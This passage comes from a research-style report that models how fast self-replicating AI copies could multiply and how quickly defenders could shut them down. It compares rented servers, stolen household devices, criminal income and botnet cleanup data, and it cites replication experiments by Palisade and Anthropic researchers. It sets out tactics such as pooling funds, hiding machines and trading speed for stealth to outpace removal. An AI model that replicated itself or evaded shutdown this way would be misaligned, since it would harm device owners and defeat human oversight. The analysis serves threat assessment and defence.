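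The formula uses average income, which a few very profitable copies can raise a lot. If 99 copies earned $400 a day and one earned $10,400, the average would be $500, and the population could grow as in the example even though 99% of its members made almost no profit. This works only if the top earner's income pays for new copies and it can keep finding such profitable work.

### Current rents turn the example into a loss

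EconoTimes reported a rental price of $2.74 an hour per H100. At that price, eight H100s cost $526 a day, and the copy in the example loses $26 a day. Lower start-up costs or better hiding cannot make up for that loss, because the population has no surplus to spend on new copies.

Chip rents also change quickly. The hourly rent for an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to prices from the computing marketplace Ornn cited in a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). A copy that rented eight H100s and earned a steady $600 a day would have gone from a daily surplus of $84 to a daily loss of $30. The cloud company Nebius then raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable).

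Prices can fall too. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the rent for Nvidia's newer B300 chip rose from $4.55 an hour in late 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, then fell 7% within weeks because Asian data centres had lost their Chinese customers to new US export rules. The same percentage fall in H100 rents would save a copy about $37 a day. For a copy that had been making a profit of $14 a day, this would more than triple the growth rate.

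The amount of work a chip can do has also been rising. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year to autumn 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A copy would earn far more if it could sell the extra work at the old price, but competition would probably have lowered the price. Some of the gain may also come from newer chips that a copy with little money could not afford to rent.

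### Saving alone or together

The formula assumes that the copies pool their money. If each copy saved separately, with a surplus of $116 a day, it would need 26 days to save the $3,000 to start another, so the population would double every 26 days instead of every 18. A large group grows faster with a common fund because it can start a new copy whenever the fund reaches $3,000, instead of leaving money idle until each copy has saved enough.

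Pooling matters even more when people are shutting copies down. If each copy saves alone and its savings disappear with it, removing 2% of copies a day lengthens the doubling time from 26 days to 102. If the copies pool their money, it is 37 days. But defenders could then stop all growth at once by seizing or freezing the common fund.

A very small population may die out by chance even when its average growth rate is positive. If defenders shut down 2% of copies a day, about 40% of lone copies will be shut down before they have saved enough to pay for a second copy. Because later copies face the same risk, a line that starts from one copy has about a two-thirds chance of eventually dying out. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is only about 2%. The first few weeks are therefore by far the best time to stop such a population.

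Each copy could also become more capable as the population grows, which the simple formula leaves out. Some animal populations decline when they are small and grow when they are large, because their members survive or breed better in company. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) argue that AI agents could behave similarly if they share discoveries and divide up the work of acquiring computers.

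Their model is close to the one above. In each round of length τ, agents try to add new agents. A successful attempt adds κ agents for each existing one, and people or mishaps remove a share μ. When agents work independently, each with probability q of success, the population grows only if κq is greater than μ. The size of the population then doesn't affect whether it grows, because gains and losses both rise in proportion to it.

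When the agents work together, the probability of success rises with their number. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions, which a larger group can explore more fully. They assume that each doubling of the population cuts the remaining chance of failure by a fixed proportion. In their illustration, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. A laboratory that tested those 16 would conclude that the population was shrinking, but a population running the same model would begin to grow once it reached about 463 agents.

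That threshold depends heavily on how much the agents gain from collaboration, which nobody has measured for this task. Doubling the gain assumed in the illustration would lower the threshold to about 86 agents, while halving the gain would raise the threshold to more than 13,000. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and do not claim that any existing population is near a threshold. They also point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published tests of agent teams on cybersecurity tasks go no higher than 16 agents.

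The theory is mainly about agents that gain access to computers by hacking, but the reasoning also applies to agents that pay for access. Members of a group could tell each other which clients pay and which cloud companies ask few questions, raising income and lowering start-up costs for every member. But shared methods would also make the members easier to recognise, so the removal rate could rise as the group grows.

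### The time it takes to set up a copy

Money is not the only limit on speed. A copy has to open an account, wait for a server and download its weights before it can earn anything. Suppose this takes τ days. The copies that start work today are the ones the population paid for τ days ago, when it was smaller by a factor of exp(−gτ). The formula becomes

g + d = ((e − c)/K) · exp(−gτ).

This equation has no simple solution for g, but a computer can solve it easily. In the invented example with no removal, a three-day delay lengthens the doubling time only from 18 days to 20. A two-week delay, perhaps because a cloud company reviews each new account, would lengthen it to 26.

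The set-up delay matters much more for a very profitable population. If each copy made enough surplus every day to pay for another, the population would double in about 17 hours without a delay and in about two days with a three-day delay. Set-up time then begins to limit growth more than money does, so even with ten times the surplus, doubling would still take about 20 hours.

Transferring and installing a copy may take less than an hour, as in Palisade's experiments, but a cloud company can make a new customer wait for days. That wait roughly limits how fast a paying population can double. Manual review of new accounts that request expensive chips would therefore slow even a rich population, whether or not the reviewers realised the customer was an AI.

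### What happens when customers run out

Exponential growth lasts only while each new copy earns as much as the earlier ones. Suppose all the work that copies can find is worth $500 million a year, about three-fifths of what Chainalysis estimated that ransomware groups collected in 2024. In the invented example, where each copy earns $500 a day, the population grows at its full rate until about 2,700 copies are earning all of the available $1.37 million a day. Any further copies have to share the same money.

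Growth stops when the average copy earns just enough to cover its rent and its share of the cost of replacing copies that people have shut down. If the pool pays P dollars a day, the population settles at

N = P / (c + dK).

With no removal and rent at $384 a day, the pool supports about 3,600 servers. The table gives the equivalent numbers at several 2026 prices, again with start-up capital of $3,000.

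| H100 price per hour | Rent for eight chips per day | Copies supported, no removal | Copies supported, 2% removed daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (invented) | $384 | 3,600 | 3,100 |
| $2.74 (EconoTimes, transactions) | $526 | 2,600 | 2,300 |
| $3.28 (정, September) | $630 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| $3.53 (EconoTimes, advertised) | $678 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| $4.50 (Asianet Newsable, Nebius) | $864 | 1,600 | 1,500 |

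At $2 an hour, removing 2% of copies a day doubles the population's doubling time but lowers the final number of copies by only about 14%. Moderate removal mostly delays growth. Removal prevents growth only when copies are removed faster than they can pay for new ones.

At the example's full rate, one copy would take about seven months to grow to 2,700 copies, or 14 months if 2% were removed each day. Three thousand servers with 15 agents each would run 45,000 agents, about 50% more than Anthropic's main internal platform runs.

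Real markets would slow the population earlier than this, because competition would push income below $500 before the copies ran out of customers. In the example, growth stops once income has fallen by 23%, or by 11% if 2% of the copies are removed each day. A population with thin margins could therefore stop growing while it held only a small part of the market. Growth would resume if the copies learned to do new kinds of work, so the limit on the population's size would rise with their abilities.

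The copies would also compete for chips. About 29,000 H100s, enough for 3,600 servers, is a small number for the industry. Epoch AI estimates that the Google TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the combined computing power of two million H100s. But most new chips have buyers before they are switched on. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the rental capacity due to come online until August or September.

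### METR's larger estimate

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) started from existing criminal income. Its main example was business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a company's manager or supplier to get a payment sent to their own account. METR estimated that AI agents with 5% of this market would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to a population of thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, each a unit of AI labour that matches one human worker.

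The 5% share is an assumption, and the size of the market is uncertain. The FBI recorded about $2.8 billion in losses from business email compromise for 2024, and 5% of that is about $140 million. METR's "hundreds of millions" therefore requires a worldwide market larger than the losses reported to the FBI. This is plausible, since many victims live elsewhere or never report the crime, but criminals keep only part of what victims lose.

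METR also assumed that agents could obtain chips without being legitimate customers. It thought shell companies would get them past basic identity checks, and that they could otherwise buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. It estimated that gaming chips made up about 10% of the computing power then available for running models. METR expected competent agents to hide most of their machines from the authorities, which amounts to assuming a low removal rate.

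Converting money into human-equivalents also requires guessing how many agents a server can run and how much useful work each one does. At $2.74 per chip-hour, $500 million a year pays for about 2,600 large servers, which could run 39,000 agents at 15 per server. If each agent did one person's job, that would be 39,000 human-equivalents. An agent that works around the clock puts in about four times a person's weekly hours, so the figure could reach 156,000 if an hour of its work were as good as an hour of a person's. The figure would be lower if the agents failed at most of their tasks.

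Even $140 million a year would support about 11,000 agents, so METR's lower figure, in the thousands, is easy to reach if the income exists. Millions of agents would require several billion dollars a year at current rents, or a much more efficient model. A small model would get closer, since $500 million a year would rent about 21,000 H100s, enough for roughly 190,000 agents at nine per chip. But a weaker model would probably also earn less.

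Cheaper chips would help this population less than they would have in 2024, because their rents have risen along with everything else. Asianet Newsable reports that rents for Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, have risen about 65% since January 2026, and that even the six-year-old A100 costs more than it did at the start of the year. Better software partly offsets this, since each chip can now serve more agents. On balance, 2026 prices change METR's population estimate by a factor of perhaps two, while the assumed share of the criminal market could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

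METR estimated how large the population might become, but not how quickly it would grow. Its scenario also depends on criminal income, which works differently from freelance earnings. Agents that took 5% of an existing criminal market would take some of it from human criminals, and might enlarge the market by reaching victims whom people had not found worth the effort. They would probably also be removed at a higher rate than copies doing lawful work.

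### Servers that bought more servers with bitcoin

One experiment has run the whole financial cycle, though in a simulated market and without an AI model. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a fleet of servers that share freely licensed videos. Each server pays its rent from its own bitcoin wallet and, when it has enough money, rents another server and installs the same software on it. A person starts the first one, and fixed rules govern every decision after that.

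Twice a day, each server checks how many days of rent it can still afford. If its lease has less than two days left, it sends its remaining money to the richest server it can find and lets the lease expire. If the lease has less than 30 days left, it pays for an extension. Otherwise it may start a new server, only if it would still have about 90 days' rent afterwards. The new server starts with 30 days of rent and 40% of the bitcoin its parent has left after paying for the new server.

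Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the actual software against a private copy of the bitcoin network and an imitation of SporeStack, a company that rents out servers for cryptocurrency. A simulated day took about 22 seconds. Each server cost €98 for 30 days, or €3.27 a day.

In the first run, the founding server received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, doubling about every five days. The number held steady until day 48, then fell, and the last server expired on day 153. The money bought about 3,060 server-days, and adding servers only used them up sooner. Rapid growth in the number of copies is therefore weak evidence that a population supports itself, because the population may be spending its starting money.

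In the second run, a program paid the servers an income. The fleet grew from one server to about 70 in 60 days, doubling roughly every ten days. It then stayed between about 40 and 80 for the rest of the 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. The experimenters imposed that ceiling because their workstation could not handle many more servers. They suspended all income when the fleet reached 60 servers and restored it when the number fell to 40.

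Dogariu and Pouwelse set income unrealistically high, at about ten times the rent, because their test network lost roughly half of all payments. Even at five times the rent, a server would have a profit margin of 400%, and the formula with start-up capital of eight days' rent would give a doubling time of under two days. The fleet grew much more slowly because its rules required large reserves. After having a child, a parent needed to save about 70 more days' rent before it could have another, and its newest child needed to save about 90. The founding server also began with about 13 months' rent in hand, so growth from income alone would probably have been slower than even the ten-day figure implies.

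Careful saving therefore slows growth, so less cautious servers might be expected to take over. The experiment tested this by letting each new server inherit its parent's level of caution with a small random change. While income was flowing, the less cautious half produced new servers about 50% faster. They did not die more often when income stopped, although the pauses were short. In a real population, such selection could gradually lower the start-up capital and speed up growth. But the evidence is mixed, because the most cautious third of the servers also became a larger share of the fleet over the run.

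About 160 of the 270 servers lasted less than 80 days, while a few that received good income early survived for most of the run and produced many of the new servers. A self-funded population of AI copies could look similar, with a few rich copies supporting growth while most fail.

The experiment is good evidence that software can manage rent, savings and reproduction without human help. It says very little about whether a population of AI copies could grow in the real economy:

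- The income came from the experimenters. Nobody had to want the service, and Dogariu and Pouwelse leave the question of who would pay for it to future work. They calculate that the fleet's storage costs about ten times as much as ordinary commercial storage.
- The imitation hosting company had a fixed price, did not refuse customers and never closed an account for abuse. The fleet also depended on this one company, which in reality could raise its price or shut the fleet out.
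- The servers were cheap. A server with eight H100s costs $526 a day, so $10,000 would keep one running for 19 days.

The fleet was also still under human control. Each server checked the project's code repository every minute and installed any update. Whoever controlled the repository could have shut down every server with one change. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this arrangement with voting by users, which would remove the simplest way to stop the fleet.

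### A plausible range

A margin of 10% to 50% over rent seems a reasonable assumption for copies that have found profitable work in a competitive market. Start-up capital of seven to 30 days' rent allows for a week or a month paid in advance, with some failures. The highest margin and lowest start-up capital give a doubling time of about ten days, while the lowest margin and highest capital give about seven months. If people removed 1% of copies a day, the faster-growing population would still double every 11 days, but the slower one would shrink.

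The population could grow faster if its income were several times the rent, as it might be for a stolen model that nobody else could sell at the same price. It could then double every few days, until set-up time or a shortage of customers slowed it. The growth of copies that pay no rent depends instead on finding machines to steal.

Most of the range in doubling time comes from the profit margin. In the invented example, 10% more income shortens the doubling time from 18 days to 13, and 10% less lengthens it to 32. A 10% change in start-up capital changes it by only about two days either way. The margin is also the only one of these quantities that can turn growth into decline without any action by defenders, and it has so far been well below zero in the trials that measured both income and costs.

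No published trial has measured the margin well. Running many agents on the same open-weight model for several months, and publishing everything they earned and spent, would narrow the range far more than better estimates of rents or set-up times would.

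## How fast could a population grow on stolen machines?

In theory, a population of copies on stolen machines could double in about an hour, if it had an endless supply of poorly defended servers with data-centre chips. On cheap household devices, which are much easier to take over but very slow, doubling would take days. Both estimates extrapolate from laboratory tests, and nobody has shown either kind of growth on the open internet.

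### Growth without rent

Copies running on stolen machines pay no rent, so they don't need customers, and the lack of profit that holds back a self-funded population doesn't limit them. Their growth depends on the supply of vulnerable machines, the time it takes to set up a copy and the share of attempts that succeed.

Suppose each copy works on one target at a time and spends T days on each attempt, including the search. A share s of the machines it tries can host a copy and are still free, and it succeeds on those with probability p. Each round then multiplies the population by 1 + ps. If people shut down a share d of the copies each day, the net growth rate is roughly

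g = ln(1 + ps)/T − d.

If every attempt succeeds and nobody removes any copies, the population doubles every T days. If one attempt in three succeeds, doubling takes 2.4 times as long.

The supply of machines affects growth through s. This share is small when most machines are well defended or too weak to run the model, and it falls as the population fills the suitable ones. Suppose the world has room for 133,000 copies and each copy picks its targets at random. Under the standard model of limited growth, one copy's descendants would fill half the places after about 17 doubling times and 99% after nearly seven more. The shortage of machines would hardly slow growth until the copies had taken a large fraction of the suitable ones.

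### The fastest case

Palisade used a simulator to estimate how quickly its agents could multiply. According to Demystify (2026), an unsigned web summary, the simulation produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. This is about one doubling every 53 minutes, nearly the same as the 54 minutes per copy in Palisade's real chain of three copies.

The simulation assumes unlimited weak targets with suitable chips and no defenders, so it gives an upper bound. Another twelve hours at the same rate would produce about 170 million copies, far more than the world's data centres could hold.

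The result also depends heavily on the success rate. Every attempt in the real chain worked, but the same model succeeded in only a third of its attempts in Palisade Research's main trials. At that rate, if failures took as long as successes, twelve hours would produce about 50 copies instead of 13,000.

The Toronto worm is a more realistic comparison, because it spread through a whole network and many of its attempts failed. It took about five days to spread from one machine to half of the 33, doubling roughly every 30 hours. It was slow even though its model ran on the researchers' own data-centre chips. The worm had only a few dozen targets, all vulnerable, so the doubling time on the internet could be shorter or longer.

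### Fifteen television boxes

Few vulnerable servers have expensive chips, but millions of homes have a cheap device with poor security. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities.

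The study tested parts of the process separately. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model with nine billion parameters, tried to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware and succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. These included a small hobbyist board, a Google AI chip and a PC with an RTX 4090 gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

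A conventional worm usually works only on the kinds of device its author prepared for. A model that can figure out new hardware by itself has more machines to choose from, which raises s.

The model's success rate at set-up also rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation passed its notes to the next, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*. If set-up takes 28 hours, a rise from 45% to 84% shortens the doubling time from about 52 hours to 32. Crawley and Tanaka's theory of cooperating agents depends on gains from shared discoveries, and this result is some evidence that such gains can be large. But the notes were about configuring software, so they may not help copies find new machines or avoid detection.

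In another experiment, the researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each and ran Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B across all of them. The model has 26 billion parameters, too many for one box, so each box held two of the model's layers and passed its results to the next. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply takes 43 minutes.

The experiment shows that such boxes can host a fairly large model. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so it doesn't show that a model could take over 15 of them and install itself.

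### A large model installing a small one

A third experiment tested the whole cycle, but in a much easier setting. The researchers built a closed network of eight emulated Android devices, which are software imitations running on cloud servers. They told an agent to spread from one to the next and set up a working language model on each.

GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test could finish without GLM-5.2 directing it. Tom's Hardware reports that the smaller models had a way to ask a larger model for help but could not use it effectively.

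GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on the devices instead of copying itself. If GLM-5.2 needed as many TV boxes per parameter as Gemma did, one copy would take about 430 boxes.

The experiment also left out most of the difficulty of breaking into devices. The emulated devices accepted commands without authentication, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). The study didn't test human defenders either, as TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic* notes.

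A self-copying model has to be capable enough to complete the cycle and small enough to run on the machines it captures. Zhou and Freeman call these limits a floor and a ceiling, and say that no model yet meets both on household devices. GLM-5.2 is capable enough but far too big for the hardware. The small models in their tests fit the hardware but make too many mistakes when they have to do all the steps in order.

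A single cheap device can run only a much smaller model. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) spent an evening testing a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on a home computer with four gigabytes of memory. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial is weak evidence, but a model that makes this kind of mistake will probably struggle to install software on an unfamiliar machine.

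### Doubling times on servers and TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman estimated how long a model running on TV boxes would need to set up a new copy, based on the boxes' speed and the number of tokens required for set-up. Tom's Hardware reported their estimates as 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. The table applies the growth formula to these figures and to Palisade's chain, assuming no removal and no shortage of machines.

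| Model and host | Set-up time | Doubling time if every attempt works | Doubling time if one in three works | One copy to 1,000 if every attempt works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B on a server with a data-centre chip | 54 minutes | 54 minutes | 2.2 hours | 9 hours |
| Qwen3.5-9B on TV boxes | 28–51 hours | 1.2–2.1 days | 2.8–5.1 days | 12–21 days |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B on TV boxes | 71–150 hours | 3.0–6.3 days | 7.1–15 days | 30–62 days |

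The results for TV boxes fit Zhou and Freeman's description of a doubling time "of days". They probably overstate how fast the copies could multiply, because set-up is only one part of replication. A new copy of Gemma also needs 15 more boxes, and the model would have to find and break into each one while producing about one token every two and a half seconds.

Even so, most of these doubling times are shorter than ten days, the fastest plausible doubling time for a self-funded population. A population on stolen devices could grow faster than one that rents its hardware, even though the devices are poor, because it doesn't have to earn money for each new copy.

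Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 "agent-years", even at 28 hours each. This figure makes the process sound much slower because it measures the total work, which a growing population shares among more and more copies. If every attempt worked, 17 doublings would turn one copy of Gemma into more than 130,000 in 50 to 106 days. The larger obstacle is getting a small model to complete even one cycle reliably.

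Better hardware would greatly speed up growth. At 0.39 tokens a second, generating roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens takes 71 to 150 hours. A gaming PC that produced 50 tokens a second could generate them in 33 to 70 minutes, about as long as Palisade's copies took on a server. The growth in the table is therefore slow mostly because the copies run on TV boxes. Home computers with good graphics cards seem a more worrying target, if copies could break into enough of them. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* also points to newer cameras and video-conferencing equipment, which have built-in chips for running small models.

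A population could also spread without putting a model on every machine. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model handles anything unexpected. Conventional worms can spread to tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes, so the number of infected devices might grow very quickly while the number of copies of the model grew slowly. But ordinary code is easier to recognise, and the devices without a model would depend on those that had one.

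Fast growth makes the copies easier to detect. Each new installation moves gigabytes of weights to a device that doesn't normally receive such transfers, and a model split across several devices sends traffic between them whenever it runs. TechRadar reports that Zhou and Freeman expect a trade-off between speed and stealth. A population that spread slowly enough to hide this traffic would have a longer doubling time than the table gives.

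### Two million devices, forty chips

The Kimwolf botnet, a network of infected devices that somebody controls remotely, shows how many household devices an attacker can collect. It had infected 1.8 million Android TV boxes by December 2025, according to TecnoAndroid. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, gives a later total of more than two million devices, most of them off-brand TV boxes.

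Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf to estimate how much computing power an AI population of that size would have. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B. Each copy would produce 0.39 tokens a second, for a total of about 52,000 tokens a second. Zhou and Freeman estimate that about 40 H100 chips could produce at least as much.

Forty H100s fit in five ordinary AI servers and would cost about $2,600 a day to rent at $2.74 per chip-hour. One H100 does as much work as 3,300 of these copies, which would occupy 50,000 TV boxes, so the computing that each copy steals is worth about two cents a day.

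A population running on slow stolen machines would struggle to earn enough to rent better ones. TechRadar describes how a worm might sell its work through a freelance service. If customers paid only what the computing was worth, about 3,300 copies would have to pool all their earnings to rent a single H100. Skilled work would bring in more, but few customers would want to wait 43 minutes for a page or two of writing.

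Even the output of 40 H100s assumes good conditions. The 15 boxes in the experiment were on one local network. Infected boxes would often be in different homes, and each token would have to travel through all of them. If every hand-off added a twentieth of a second, the model would run about a fifth slower. Unplugged boxes would be a bigger problem. If each box is available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together only 46% of the time. A copy could keep spare boxes to replace missing ones, but then the same two million devices would hold fewer copies.

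Comparing populations by headcount can therefore be misleading. Palisade's simulated 13,000 copies would each have a data-centre chip, so they would have at least a hundred times the computing power of the 133,000 copies on TV boxes. They could also think fast enough for a scam, a negotiation or an attack on a defended company, any of which may require quick answers that 133,000 slow copies cannot produce by working together.

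The number of copies still matters because people have to clean every infected device, however little it can compute, and this gets harder as the devices spread across more homes and countries. Some attacks also need hardly any intelligence. Kimwolf's operators used it to flood websites with traffic, and the size of such a flood depends on the number of devices and their internet connections. A population that held two million boxes could do the same, even if all its copies together generated text no faster than five servers.

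Zhou and Freeman describe this kind of population as a slow "digital slime mold", according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. They also consider a model that breaks into data centres at high speed and one that cheats people out of computing credits. TechRadar mentions an agent that steals access to a commercial AI service and leaves the account's owner to pay. Such an agent could multiply very quickly, but only while it could find more accounts to steal.

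### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. They think small models that carry their own weights from device to device may be possible soon after. The forecast is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Tom's Hardware. This index combines results from many benchmarks into one measure of general ability.

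The trend may well continue, but it is weak support for a forecast about replication. A small model could match GLM-5.2's overall score and still be worse at long tasks in which one early mistake ruins the rest. GLM-5.2 also had an easier job because it ran at full speed on a proper server, while a model on TV boxes would have to work for days through interruptions and lost connections.

Palisade's results, however, show that some small models can already complete the whole cycle on good hardware with easy targets. The model in its chain of copies, Qwen3.6-27B, has fewer than 30 billion parameters. But it would be a poor fit for TV boxes. It uses all its parameters for every token, while Gemma4-26B-A4B uses only about four billion, so Qwen would probably run several times slower on the same devices.

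A small model may soon complete Zhou and Freeman's simplified test, perhaps close to the date they predict. This would be an important result, but still some way from a population that grows on real household devices. In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical.

### The botnet warning and its critics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a much stronger claim in September 2026, when he suggested that an AI system might take over the whole internet with "a persistent botnet" in a year or less, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). The newspaper says the warning raised eyebrows among cybersecurity specialists, and that the October study appeared to be the first attempt to explain how this might happen.

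Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has accused Anthropic of "vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes a position between his and Amodei's.

The charge of exaggeration fits Amodei's warning much better than it fits the study. A botnet the size of Kimwolf would be a small part of the internet and, by the study's own estimate, would have very little computing power. Hijacking most of the internet would require a model that could get past many different defences, which the study removed from its test. Zhou and Freeman are more careful, and Saxton quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

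Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells access to closed models and the study warns about what open-weight models might do. This is a good reason for other laboratories to repeat the experiments, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. The figure of 40 H100s makes the threat look smaller, and a company that only wanted to frighten people would probably have left it out.

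The study doesn't rule out Amodei's scenario either, because it concerns weak models on weak hardware. A far more capable model that broke into data centres would have fast chips and could replicate in about an hour, as Palisade's copies did. The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate this. Jeff Watkins, the consultant who told Live Science that a model as large as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself, worries more about human attackers using AI than about rogue models. His view fits the present evidence, though a human attacker could also release the first copy.

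## When would shutting copies down no longer keep pace?

Shutdown falls behind when the average copy runs long enough to produce more than one successor. In the invented example of rented servers, a copy needs about 26 days to earn the cost of starting another, so the population grows only if copies survive longer than that on average. A copy on stolen machines might need only hours, so defenders would have to shut copies down far faster.

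If a population would double every D days when left alone, defenders have to remove a share of ln 2/D each day to stop it growing. That is about 4% a day for the rented servers, which double every 18 days, 10% for a population that doubles every week, and 23% for one that doubles every three days. These are continuous rates, which assume that removals happen evenly through the day. The best evidence on what removal rates defenders can achieve comes from past efforts to clean up ordinary malware.

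### Cleaning up after Mirai

Mirai is a worm that has infected cameras, video recorders, routers and other household devices since 2016. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports on 220 customers of a European internet provider who had infected devices. The researchers randomly assigned 123 of these customers to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, blocking most of the internet until the customer reported fixing the problem. It emailed the second group and told the third nothing for two weeks. The other 97 customers had been quarantined earlier, with a less clear message. The researchers also tracked 62 business customers, whom the provider never notified.

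The last two columns of the table convert the 14-day results into a constant daily rate and the shortest doubling time that rate could keep pace with.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected | Removal per day | Doubling time matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, improved message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 18% | 3.8 days |
| Quarantine, earlier message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours | 15% | 4.6 days |
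| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 10% | 6.6 days |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | 10% | 7.2 days |
| Business customers, no notification | 62 | 58% | 198 hours | 6% | 11 days |

Anthropic's October 2026 study of self-replicating models cites the 92% and 74% figures, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. Taken at face value, they mean that quarantine would contain a population that doubled every four days but not one that doubled every three. But the group had only 40 customers, so the 95% confidence interval for quarantine runs from about 80% to 97%, or 12% to 26% a day. That range is too wide to show whether quarantine would keep up with a three-day doubling time.

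Removal also slowed over time. By the fifth day, 88% of the quarantined customers and 60% of the unnotified ones were clean. After that, both groups cleared only about 5% of the remaining infections a day, although this estimate depends on a few customers. If that pace continued, the few infections that lasted past day five would account for more than half of the total infected time in the quarantine group. A small number of neglected machines could therefore produce many of a population's new copies.

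An AI copy would probably be harder to remove than Mirai, which disappears when the device restarts. About 37% of the infections in the unnotified group vanished within an hour, apparently because people switch devices off or unplug them. An AI copy that started again with the machine would survive this. It would also need machines that stay on, so the 6% rate for business customers is a better guide than the 10% rate for households.

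Detection is also a problem, because the provider acted only on reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation. Each day, those reports covered about a tenth of the infected devices that the researchers' best sensor detected. The quarantine results include only infections the provider knew about, so its removal rate for the whole network must have been lower.

Reinfection was surprisingly rare, with only 5 of the 97 customers from the earlier phase reappearing in the data over the next five months. Yet when Çetin and colleagues put vulnerable devices back online in a laboratory, most caught Mirai again within an hour, and one router in under two minutes. The researchers could not explain the difference. Individual infections cleared in days, but new ones replaced many of them, so the number of infected customers seen each day fell only from about 150 to just under 80 by the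 end of the experiment.

### Why some botnets come back

Police can remove a botnet much faster when central servers control its machines. In April 2011, US authorities obtained a court order and took over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers. A replacement server sent the infected machines a command to stop running the malware. Within about ten days, the number of US machines contacting the server had fallen by roughly 90%, and the botnet never recovered.

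Police from several countries seized the Emotet botnet's servers in January 2021 and used them that April to delete the malware from infected computers. By November it was spreading again, with help from another criminal botnet. People who could rebuild the network still had the code.

Full AI copies would be harder to remove than either botnet. They would have no central server to seize, and if they ran an open-weight model, anybody could download the weights and start again.

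### The limit on daily removals

The removal rate stays constant only if defenders can remove twice as many copies in the same time when there are twice as many. The Mirai provider could not always keep up. When its quarantine system was full, it emailed customers instead, which had no measurable effect.

If defenders can remove at most R copies a day and the population would otherwise grow at a rate of b a day, they can shrink it only while it has fewer than R/b copies. The population can pass that size without the copies becoming any more capable. In the rented-server example, a team that could remove 100 copies a day would keep pace with a population of up to about 2,600. If the population doubled every three days, the same team would fall behind once there were more than about 430 copies.

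Delay makes it harder for shutdowns to keep pace. While a court or company spends two weeks deciding whether it may act, a population of copies that doubles every three days grows 25-fold, and one that doubles every 18 days grows by about 70%. Agreeing in advance who may order a shutdown, and under what conditions, would therefore help most against fast growth.

The capacity to shut copies down can also rise suddenly. Once a cloud company recognises one copy, it may be able to search all its servers for others and close thousands of accounts in an afternoon. How much this helps depends on how alike the copies are and how many companies host them.

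### METR's argument and the replies

METR argued in its 2024 threat model that authorities would struggle to shut down a large population of rogue AI agents. It imagined the agents running on many small, hidden groups of machines with no common centre, so that finding one group would not expose the rest. After consulting specialists, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these groups. Governments have often weakened insurgencies and criminal hacking groups without eliminating them, which gives this conclusion some support.

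According to Futurism, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, told The Guardian in May 2026 that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. Palisade's experiment did not test this claim, because it had no defenders.

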